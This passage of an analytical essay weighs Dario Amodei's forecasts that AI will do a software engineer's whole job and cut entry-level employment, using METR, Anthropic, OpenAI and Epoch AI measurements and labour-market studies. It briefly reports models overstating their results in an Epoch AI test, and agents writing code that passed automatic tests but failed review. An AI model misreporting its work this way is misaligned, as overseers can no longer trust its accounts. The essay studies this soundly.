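One test is whether Amodei supports measures that would cost him money. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, and said this was "not in my economic interest". At Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, it would have cost the company about $420 million a year. In June he suggested higher taxes on capital gains and on AI companies, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026). These proposals count only slightly in his favour, because a proposed tax costs nothing until lawmakers pass it,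 and Anthropic's rivals would have to pay it too. Leath also reported a $200 million commitment to research on AI's effects on society. That is a substantial sum, but less than 1% of what Anthropic had raised in February.

Anthropic has given up larger sums for other reasons. Amodei said that cutting off users in China cost it several hundred million dollars, and that withholding a model called Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks hurt it commercially. Those decisions suggest that the company will sometimes lose money over a danger it believes in. No comparable sacrifice over jobs is publicly known. Amodei says Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff instead of cutting costs. Figures on how many customers follow that advice would be useful evidence.

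The charge also depends on whether the warnings help Anthropic's business. Huang and Baker think they harm the industry. Fortune (2026) cited a Gallup survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 said AI does more harm than good. Anthropic planned to tell investors that public hostility was a major risk, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo covered in August, and a Fortune headline in October listed Amodei's reputation among the risks in the company's filing. Companies include almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so this proves little. Still, a sales pitch that frightens the public and annoys fellow executives has serious drawbacks, and Amodei did not need to mention an "underclass" to tell customers that Claude would do their engineers' work.

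The timing of Amodei's statements is weaker evidence of a business motive than it seems. Critics said he was raising money when he sounded gloomy, and reporters said he was preparing to sell shares when he sounded hopeful. Both could be right if private investors want to hear how powerful the product is and the wider public wants reassurance. But an explanation that fits either tone can't be tested by tone alone. It would be easier to test if it predicted that the softer language would last until the shares were sold. That prediction would have failed, because by June, five months before the sale, Amodei was again talking about lasting job loss.

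The best evidence of whether Amodei is sincere would be Anthropic's internal forecasts and hiring plans. If they assumed little job displacement while he predicted a great deal, the case for insincerity would be very strong, but no such documents have come out. Judging by the public evidence, he probably believes his warning and also benefits from it. His interest in selling Claude casts more doubt on his claims about what it can do, such as the Davos forecast of six to twelve months, than on his claims about unemployment, which are harder to turn into sales.

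### Why his motive does not settle the forecast

A person with a financial motive can still be telling the truth, but the motive changes how much a listener learns from what they say. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that software employment will fall sharply, and then hears Amodei predict it. If he were three times as likely to give the warning when it is true as when it is false, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If he would give the same warning either way because it sells Claude, the listener should ignore it and stay at 20%. Critics who treat Amodei's interest as evidence that jobs are safe make the mistake of lowering their estimate.

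People who offer reassurance about jobs can have a financial interest too. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he didn't believe the "doom and gloom" about jobs and that the people building AI were too close to it.

The warnings could also help cause the job losses Amodei predicts. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues, according to Axios, that when executives say everyone will use AI for everything, they are trying to get people to act in ways that make it true. If managers stop hiring junior programmers because they expect AI to do the work soon, some of the predicted losses will happen whether or not AI is ready. A fall in hiring alone might only show that employers believed Amodei, so anyone checking his forecast would also need to look at what coding agents can do.

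## Whether AI now does a software engineer's whole job

By September 2026 Claude was making more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, so the company is a good test of whether automating coding also automates a software engineer's whole job. At Davos, Amodei thought AI might be able to do the whole job within six to twelve months. The six-month mark passed on 20 July 2026, and the twelve-month mark is 20 January 2027.

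### What would count as meeting the forecast

Amodei forecast that a model might do "most, maybe all" of an engineer's job, but he did not say how to measure "most", or whether the model would have to do the work in practice or only be able to. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) reported the forecast with "everything" in its headline. Requiring a model to do everything an engineer does is too strict a test of the forecast, because Amodei offered "all" only as a possibility.

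A fairer reading is that a model could do more than half of an engineer's former work, measured in hours. Amodei expected most companies to take years to adopt such a model, so the forecast depends on what the best models can do, not on how the average firm uses them. "End to end" adds a harder condition, that the model carry work from start to finish. A model that writes, tests and debugs code but needs a person to assign each task and check each result does much of the work but doesn't meet that condition.

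A company could test whether AI does a software engineer's whole job by giving a model an experienced engineer's assignments, on a large codebase that customers depend on, and letting it plan, build, release and maintain the software for several weeks. People would act only as customers or managers, saying what they wanted and answering questions. If more than half of the assignments ended in software the company was content to keep running, the forecast would have come true. Nobody has published such a test. The closest figure is from Anthropic's September review, in which Claude could lead about 26% of research and development tasks while people supervised.

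### What Anthropic measured in June 2026

Anthropic published its fullest data in *When AI builds itself*, the June document that also gave the figure of more than 80% for merged code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The timing is good evidence that Claude caused the eightfold rise since 2024, though Anthropic thought productivity had risen by less.

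In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes odd jobs that people take on because Claude makes them easy. The answers were guesses, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of their own speed with AI. In the METR (2025) trial, which Patel raised with Amodei, developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer.

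The success rates come from real sessions with Claude Code. A separate Claude read each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

That is a steep rise, though the method probably overstates Claude's performance. A user who misses a mistake won't correct it, and a judge from the same family of models may miss it too. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, and their choices change as they learn what it is good at. Anthropic warned that such changes can affect the rates in the short term.

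In one of these open-ended problems, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the failures, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic said this would normally take two to three days. In another case, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. No company would have hired someone for four years to do that, so Claude got more software work done in this case without taking any from an engineer.

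In both cases a person chose the problem. According to Anthropic, its staff still set the goals, decided which results to trust and recognised when an approach was a dead end. They also reviewed code. The automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents and could not replace human reviewers.

Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude makes such decisions. It took 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

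The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Claude made every such decision, a project would gain when the researcher would have chosen badly but often lose when the researcher would have chosen well, and nobody can tell beforehand which case they are in.

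### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the research group behind that 2025 trial, runs the best-known outside test of how much AI can do alone. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

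p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, three times the estimate for Opus 4.5 that Amodei had cited in January. That figure was very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

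METR added longer tasks for its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Astra may not be the best model for this kind of work, since it scored 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering tests, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

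A model with a time horizon of a week may still be unable to do a week of an engineer's work at a company. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can usually be scored by a computer. The people timed on them were skilled but new to each problem, so an engineer who knew the code would have been quicker. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In its 2025 work, agents wrote code that passed the automatic tests but rarely passed a manual review.

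A 50% chance can also be an average across tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. An engineer who knew which tasks these were could rely on the model for the ones it always completed and not use it for the ones it always failed, but would have to check its work on an unfamiliar task.

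Agents have sometimes done jobs far longer than their measured time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but the length of the job mattered less when the goal was precisely defined. C has a published standard for what a correct compiler does, and a ported game has an original to copy.

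Some practitioners think the best models can already do the job. The engineers' newsletter Latent.Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on practical tasks. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right", for less than $6 an hour, and reported that it had deployed and debugged entire systems in one attempt. The report is worth taking seriously as evidence of what Astra can do when skilled users direct it. But those users picked the tasks and judged the results, and the dispute is over whether AI can do that part of the job.

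### Results on companies' own work

OpenAI has published the most about how agents handle work inside AI companies, which is messier than a benchmark. In November it reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The inference coding is the closest of the three to ordinary software engineering, and a 25% success rate is far short of "most".

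Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal results from OpenAI and Google with the task lengths that METR's chart would lead people to expect. For the same models at 80% reliability, the expected task length was 33 times what OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times what Google found on its own. Naam's figures imply that an agent could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

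Putting the 12 minutes and the 46% into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's real research work. This rough calculation assumes the two figures describe the same kind of task, but two hours is still far short of a working week.

Naam answers several objections. One is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Another, that Anthropic may be well ahead, is harder to dismiss because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

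In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks that long and still fail half of those that would take an afternoon. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

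### Tests of judgment and invention

METR's November update included tasks with no ready answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who argues alongside Arvind Narayanan that engineers will keep their jobs, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

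In October the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are little evidence that they could have invented it.

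*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes two case studies. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and a large computing budget, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

Most software engineers never invent a training method, so these failures don't show that AI would fail at an ordinary engineer's job. The case studies are more relevant. In them, agents managed the engineering alone, but not the decisions about what to try and whether the answer was any good. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are also a practical problem for employers, because a manager who relied on the agent's own account would have approved work that had mostly failed.

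### How much faster people work with AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot experiment in which people had up to eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the experiment compared two models and had no group working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a script's speed is easy to measure.

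METR also estimated how much Anthropic's overall progress has sped up, after spending eleven weeks with the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

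Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its visitors had found most informative.

The estimated gains at Anthropic are largest for code and smallest for results. Engineers merged eight times as much code, researchers thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. The estimates use different dates and definitions, but this order is expected if people and computing power still limit the rest of the work.

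The effect has been growing. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In February, Amodei had guessed that the speed-up was 15% to 20%. His guess and METR's estimate measure slightly different things, but a change in method is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

### Why people still choose the goals and check the work

Whoever writes a benchmark task does part of the engineer's job before the model starts, by deciding what is worth doing and what counts as success. Training also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model can therefore become excellent at completing the tasks it is given but remain poor at choosing which tasks are worth doing.

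Engineers also have to check the AI's work, and better models reduce this burden less than one might expect. A hypothetical engineer has ten tasks in a week, each of which would take her four hours by hand. An agent attempts all ten, but she doesn't know which attempts failed, so she spends an hour checking each one and then redoes the failures herself.

| Agent's success rate | Hours spent checking | Hours spent redoing failures | Total, compared with 40 by hand |
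|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 95% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |

At 80%, AI has saved more than half of her hours, but she still handles every task. Going from 50% to 80% saves her 12 hours, while going from 95% to 99% saves less than two. After that, she saves more time only if checking gets quicker or she stops doing it. An employer might accept unchecked code in an internal tool but not in a payment system. The employer might also let a second model do the checking, once that model catches far more than a third of serious bugs.

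The example leaves out the time she spent choosing the ten tasks. But it shows why an employer could need fewer engineers long before AI does the whole job, since 18 hours of work is less than half of 40.

### Whether the human share has been shrinking

Over the year before June 2026, Anthropic staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Claude could lead none of the company's research and development tasks in February and about 26% in September. There is less evidence of progress outside Anthropic. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI could rely on AI to do grew between June and October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. METR's tests of judgment show where models fall short, but they are too new to show how fast the models are catching up.

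Anthropic thinks AI may eventually learn judgment, just as it learned to explain jokes. But it concedes that judgment may not come from more computation and data, in which case progress would need a new idea. The results so far fit either view. Claude's choices at difficult moments improved within months, but researchers at their best still usually chose better.

On this evidence, the Davos forecast is on course to be wrong, and "maybe all" is out of reach by January 2027 on any reasonable definition. If the share of tasks that Claude can lead kept rising in a straight line from zero in February, it would reach about 40% by 20 January 2027. Faster growth could take it past half. But two data points are too few to establish a trend, the tasks include research as well as programming, and people would still be supervising. OpenAI's agents are further from meeting the forecast, since they fail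 three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks.

A miss would mean that Amodei's shortest estimate was too short. It would not prove that he was badly miscalibrated, because he said only that it "might" happen and gave no probability. The longer estimate he gave Patel in February, of one or two years for end-to-end coding, extends to early 2028.

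## What has happened to software employment

Employers could need fewer engineers well before AI can do the whole job, so software jobs could still be at risk even if Amodei's Davos forecast turns out to be wrong. The number of software developers in the United States was still growing slowly at the last official count. But companies were hiring less than half as many engineers as in 2022, and young people had the most trouble finding work. AI is probably one of the causes, though nobody has established how much it contributed.

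### Jobs, vacancies and hires

The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of developers was about 1.4% higher than the 1,693,800 listed for 2024 in *National Employment Trends*, part of the Labor Department's O*NET database of occupations. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, pointed out that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly.

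These counts rule out a collapse before 2026, but they are too early to show much effect from coding agents, since Claude Code wasn't generally available until May 2025.

Data on job postings are more recent. US postings for software developers rose almost 15% from February 2025, when Claude Code launched in preview, to June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%, according to the job site Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab. Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

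The choice of starting date makes the recovery look larger. On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, Indeed's index of software postings stood at 66.04, with February 2020 as 100, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. By June 2026 it had risen only 10% from that level, to about 72.5. The timing of the launch is also poor evidence that coding agents started the recovery, because few employers would have changed their hiring plans for a tool still in limited preview.

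The low level of postings partly reflects an earlier boom. Software was the only field where postings more than doubled in 2022, and they then fell faster than in other fields, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By February 2025 they were about 35% below their level of five years earlier, compared with 19% for marketing and 8% for sales.

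The recovery may already have stalled at technology companies. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) found that open engineering roles at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Indeed's figures stop in June and cover employers of every kind, so some of the demand may have moved to companies outside the technology industry. University staff have noticed the same shift, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). They said most of their graduates still find work, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI.

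Vacancies also overstate hiring. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022, and the number had fallen every year in between. Since January 2024, open engineering roles had risen 44% while hiring had fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Or companies may be advertising more jobs they are in no hurry to fill, which takes little effort now that AI can write the advertisements.

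Outside the United States, software's share of all job postings has been rising in most of the large, developed economies that Indeed tracks, with Germany and France as the exceptions. This share can rise even when software postings fall, if other postings fall faster.

### Slower growth in programming jobs

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found a slowdown of about 3 percentage points a year in the growth of coding employment. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The study defines "coders" as workers in any occupation in which programming is an important skill, including web developers and database administrators. They make up about 3.7% of US workers, according to The Decoder.

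Their main difficulty was that coders might have suffered only because the industries that employ them did. To allow for this, they calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce:

g* = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of all coders who work in a given industry, and g is the growth of total employment in that industry. Suppose 40% of coders work for IT contractors, whose staff grows by 1%, and 60% work in industries growing by 3%. Coding jobs should then grow by 2.2%. If they grow by only 0.2%, something has held back coding jobs in particular, because other jobs at the same companies, such as accounting and sales, grew faster.

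Crane and Soto found that industry trends explained some of the slowdown, but that a substantial part was specific to coders. If annual growth ran 3 points lower for three years, the country would have about 9%, or some 600,000, fewer coding jobs than it otherwise would. Hardly anyone would have noticed, because those jobs were never created and the total was still rising.

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the whole slowdown. Crane and Soto compare the periods before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI were the main cause, growth should have slowed most in 2025 and 2026, when agents could do far more than the early chatbots.

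### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

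Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers saw no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

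More than half of the 19% gap reflects an actual fall in employment, and the rest reflects growth in other occupations that the exposed ones didn't share, so the figure doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. The exposed groups also include customer service and much office work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software development among the occupations where employment of young workers fell substantially. Pay for young developers rose somewhat faster than for older ones for a time, perhaps because companies had mostly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

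Young workers did worst in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. The researchers sorted people's requests to Claude into those asking it to do a task and those asking for help with one. Occupations with more requests to do the task had lost more young workers, while those with more requests for help showed no such pattern. Some experienced workers in those occupations had even gained. This is the study's best evidence that AI is a cause, because high interest rates would not obviously harm young workers more when AI does the task than when it helps.

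ADP's clients, however, are larger than the average company and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in a large government survey. For professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. Those industries employ many software developers, so the finding is probably more reliable for software than for the whole economy.

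In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure of jobs' exposure to AI, based on what people use Claude for at work. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with Claude covering 75% of their tasks. The economists then used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

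This result is reassuring about office workers in general, but it gives almost no information about software developers. The method can detect only differences of roughly one percentage point or more in a group that contains a quarter of all workers. Software developers held about 1.4% of US jobs in 2022, by Crane and Soto's figures, so they make up less than 6% of that group. Their unemployment rate could have risen by well over 10 points without the method detecting it.

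Massenkoff and McCrory did find a slowdown in hiring. The share of people aged 22 to 25 who start a job in an unexposed occupation each month had held steady at about 2%. The share who start one in the most exposed occupations had dropped by 14% compared with 2022, though this result was "just barely statistically significant". Workers over 25 saw no such drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to publish a study that gave its chief executive's warning so little support.

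Studies from other countries disagree. Researchers have found that AI reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United Kingdom from 2022, much as in the United States, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that the use of AI had little effect on the pay or employment of Danish workers, as Crane and Soto report. The Danish study dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the effects of coding agents since then.

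### Rival explanations

Software companies had several other reasons to stop hiring in 2022. In March the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which made it harder to fund companies that lose money while they grow. Many software companies had also overhired during the pandemic. In autumn 2025, Indeed economist Laura Ullrich still attributed part of the slowdown in technology hiring to that overstaffing, according to CIO Dive. A change in US tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software at once, starting in 2022. A start-up that spent all its revenue on programmers could owe tax despite making no profit. Companies that had got used to remote work could also hire programmers abroad more easily.

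Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at companies in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
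| Opportunities for remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to make no difference to the gap, but the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how high rates affect software start-ups. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is better evidence against rates as the cause.

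Education matters more and is hard to interpret. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so comparing only jobs with similar numbers of graduates may hide part of AI's own effect. If so, the 18-point figure is closer to the truth. But graduates' prospects may have worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, in which case the 9-point figure is closer.

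The researchers tested whether the tax change and the hiring excess explained the gap by leaving out computer occupations, and then technology companies. The gap hardly changed. This is good evidence that the whole pattern isn't just a technology slump, but it doesn't show how much the slump hurt software, because the test leaves out software jobs. Their test for offshoring has the same limit. They found the gap even in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, but companies can easily move programming jobs to another country.

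Crane and Soto's method has a different limitation. It removes the effect of anything that shrinks an industry evenly, as a general shortage of investment might. But the tax change applied to the cost of developing software, so it affected programmers more than accountants at the same companies, as offshoring would. The effects of both remain in the 3 points that Crane and Soto attribute to a shock specific to coders.

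The pandemic boom explains part of the fall in employment among the young. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and it has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 left young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level.

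The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards offered a simpler explanation in her interview with Platformer. When many people apply for each job, employers ask for more experience, and beginners lose out. She thought the weak labour market could explain almost everything that had happened to young workers, and AI "some of it for some of them". Her account explains less well the difference between young Americans in exposed and unexposed jobs, who faced the same economy. One possible reason for the difference is that exposed jobs usually require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and a hiring freeze keeps them out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

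About 7.1% of recent computing graduates were unemployed, according to an Associated Press analysis, and graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have work. Part of the reason is unrelated to demand, since so many students enrolled in computing during the coding boom.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole decline. The general slump probably caused most of the fall in software hiring in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do little of an engineer's work. AI is a more plausible cause of the continued decline in employment among young workers since 2025, because the older causes should have been fading by then.

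### How junior hiring can fall while total employment holds

Since 2022, fewer people have left exposed jobs and fewer have joined them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' departure rate dropped in every group of occupations, and that the drop in the most exposed group was no smaller than in the least exposed. Companies had stopped replacing young staff who grew older, but were mostly not dismissing young workers.

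For example, a hypothetical company employs 1,000 engineers and hires 25 graduates a year at age 22. The graduates all stay for at least four years, so the company has 100 engineers aged 22 to 25. It then cuts its graduate hiring to 15 a year and changes nothing else.

| Years after the cut | Engineers aged 22 to 25 | Older engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 900 | 990 |
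| 2 | 80 | 900 | 980 |
| 4 | 60 | 900 | 960 |

After four years, the young group has shrunk by 40% and the total by 4%, without any dismissals. If the company also hires ten extra experienced engineers a year, the total doesn't fall. From the fifth year, fewer people turn 26 and join the older group, so the company has to keep recruiting experienced engineers from outside. Companies can't all do that at once, because somebody has to train those engineers.

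Job postings show the same preference for experience. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some jobs were in both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice, and beginners have mostly book knowledge. A software company may therefore want an experienced engineer to direct AI agents and see little use for a graduate who would have spent the first year on small fixes.

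That would make Amodei's warning about junior staff more accurate, at least so far, than his comparison with farming, where machinery eventually cut the need for workers of every age.

### Block's layoffs and "AI washing"

In February 2026 Block, the financial technology company behind Square and Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with "smaller and flatter teams", and cited improvements in AI models in late 2025. The layoffs looked like the first large example of what Amodei had described at Davos a month before.

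Narayanan and Kapoor call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that Block had pushed AI on everyone but that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay.

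The growth figures support the critics. Takeda put the layoffs at 40% of the workforce. A company that triples in size and then loses 40% of its staff is still 1.8 times its original size, which looks more like the end of a hiring spree than AI replacing engineers. But Takeda's account is only one employee's, and AI may also let an overstaffed company cut more deeply. Edwards told Platformer that such decisions rarely have one cause and that "the company itself might not know" how much AI contributed. Companies then mention AI in the press release, she said, because investors reward that explanation most.

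Narayanan and Kapoor found similar cases at other companies. Snap's chief executive gave AI as the main reason for laying off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and 150 of the jobs were in a division that makes augmented reality products. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the company's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

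They also cite a New York form that, since March 2025, has asked companies announcing mass layoffs to tick a box if AI contributed. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, the coffee company Nespresso, and its filing covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. But the forms may understate AI's role as much as press releases exaggerate it, because a company that wants to impress investors with AI has good reason to mention it in a press release and none to mention it on a government form. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

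In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, but 21% had made large cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and another 39% had made smaller ones for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difference as evidence that executives have fallen for a misleading story. Even so, people lost jobs because of AI, or at least because of forecasts like Amodei's. If the forecasts prove wrong, the companies may have to hire again.

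According to Cherny, Anthropic was still hiring as fast as it could in May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code. So a growing company doesn't necessarily need fewer engineers when AI writes most of its code. But Amodei expected Anthropic's need for junior staff to fall first, and a company can be short of good engineers while turning beginners away. The number of graduates Anthropic hires each year would be a better test of his forecast than its total headcount.

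### What the data can test so far

Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years runs until May 2030. After the first year, nothing close to half had disappeared. If the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured kept growing by 4 points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by the deadline. That projection extends a straight line through two data points and covers only workers of a certain age in exposed occupations. It also includes every cause of the gap, so AI's part would be smaller. On present trends the forecast would fail, though by less than critics who call it ridiculous might expect. It could still come true if the decline speeds up.

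Amodei's remark at Davos that software might be showing "just a little beginnings" of an effect has held up well. The evidence is mixed for his claim that demand for engineers may rise while people and AI work together, because vacancies have risen since early 2025 but companies hired fewer engineers. His warning of an eventual 90% fall in demand has no date, so employment figures cannot yet be evidence against it.

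The data don't support the optimists much either. Narayanan and Kapoor were right to reject predictions of mass layoffs of engineers by 2026, but growth of 1.4% in a year is far short of the boom that cheaper software was supposed to bring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 10% more software developers over the decade to 2035, down from the 16% it projected a year earlier for the decade to 2034.

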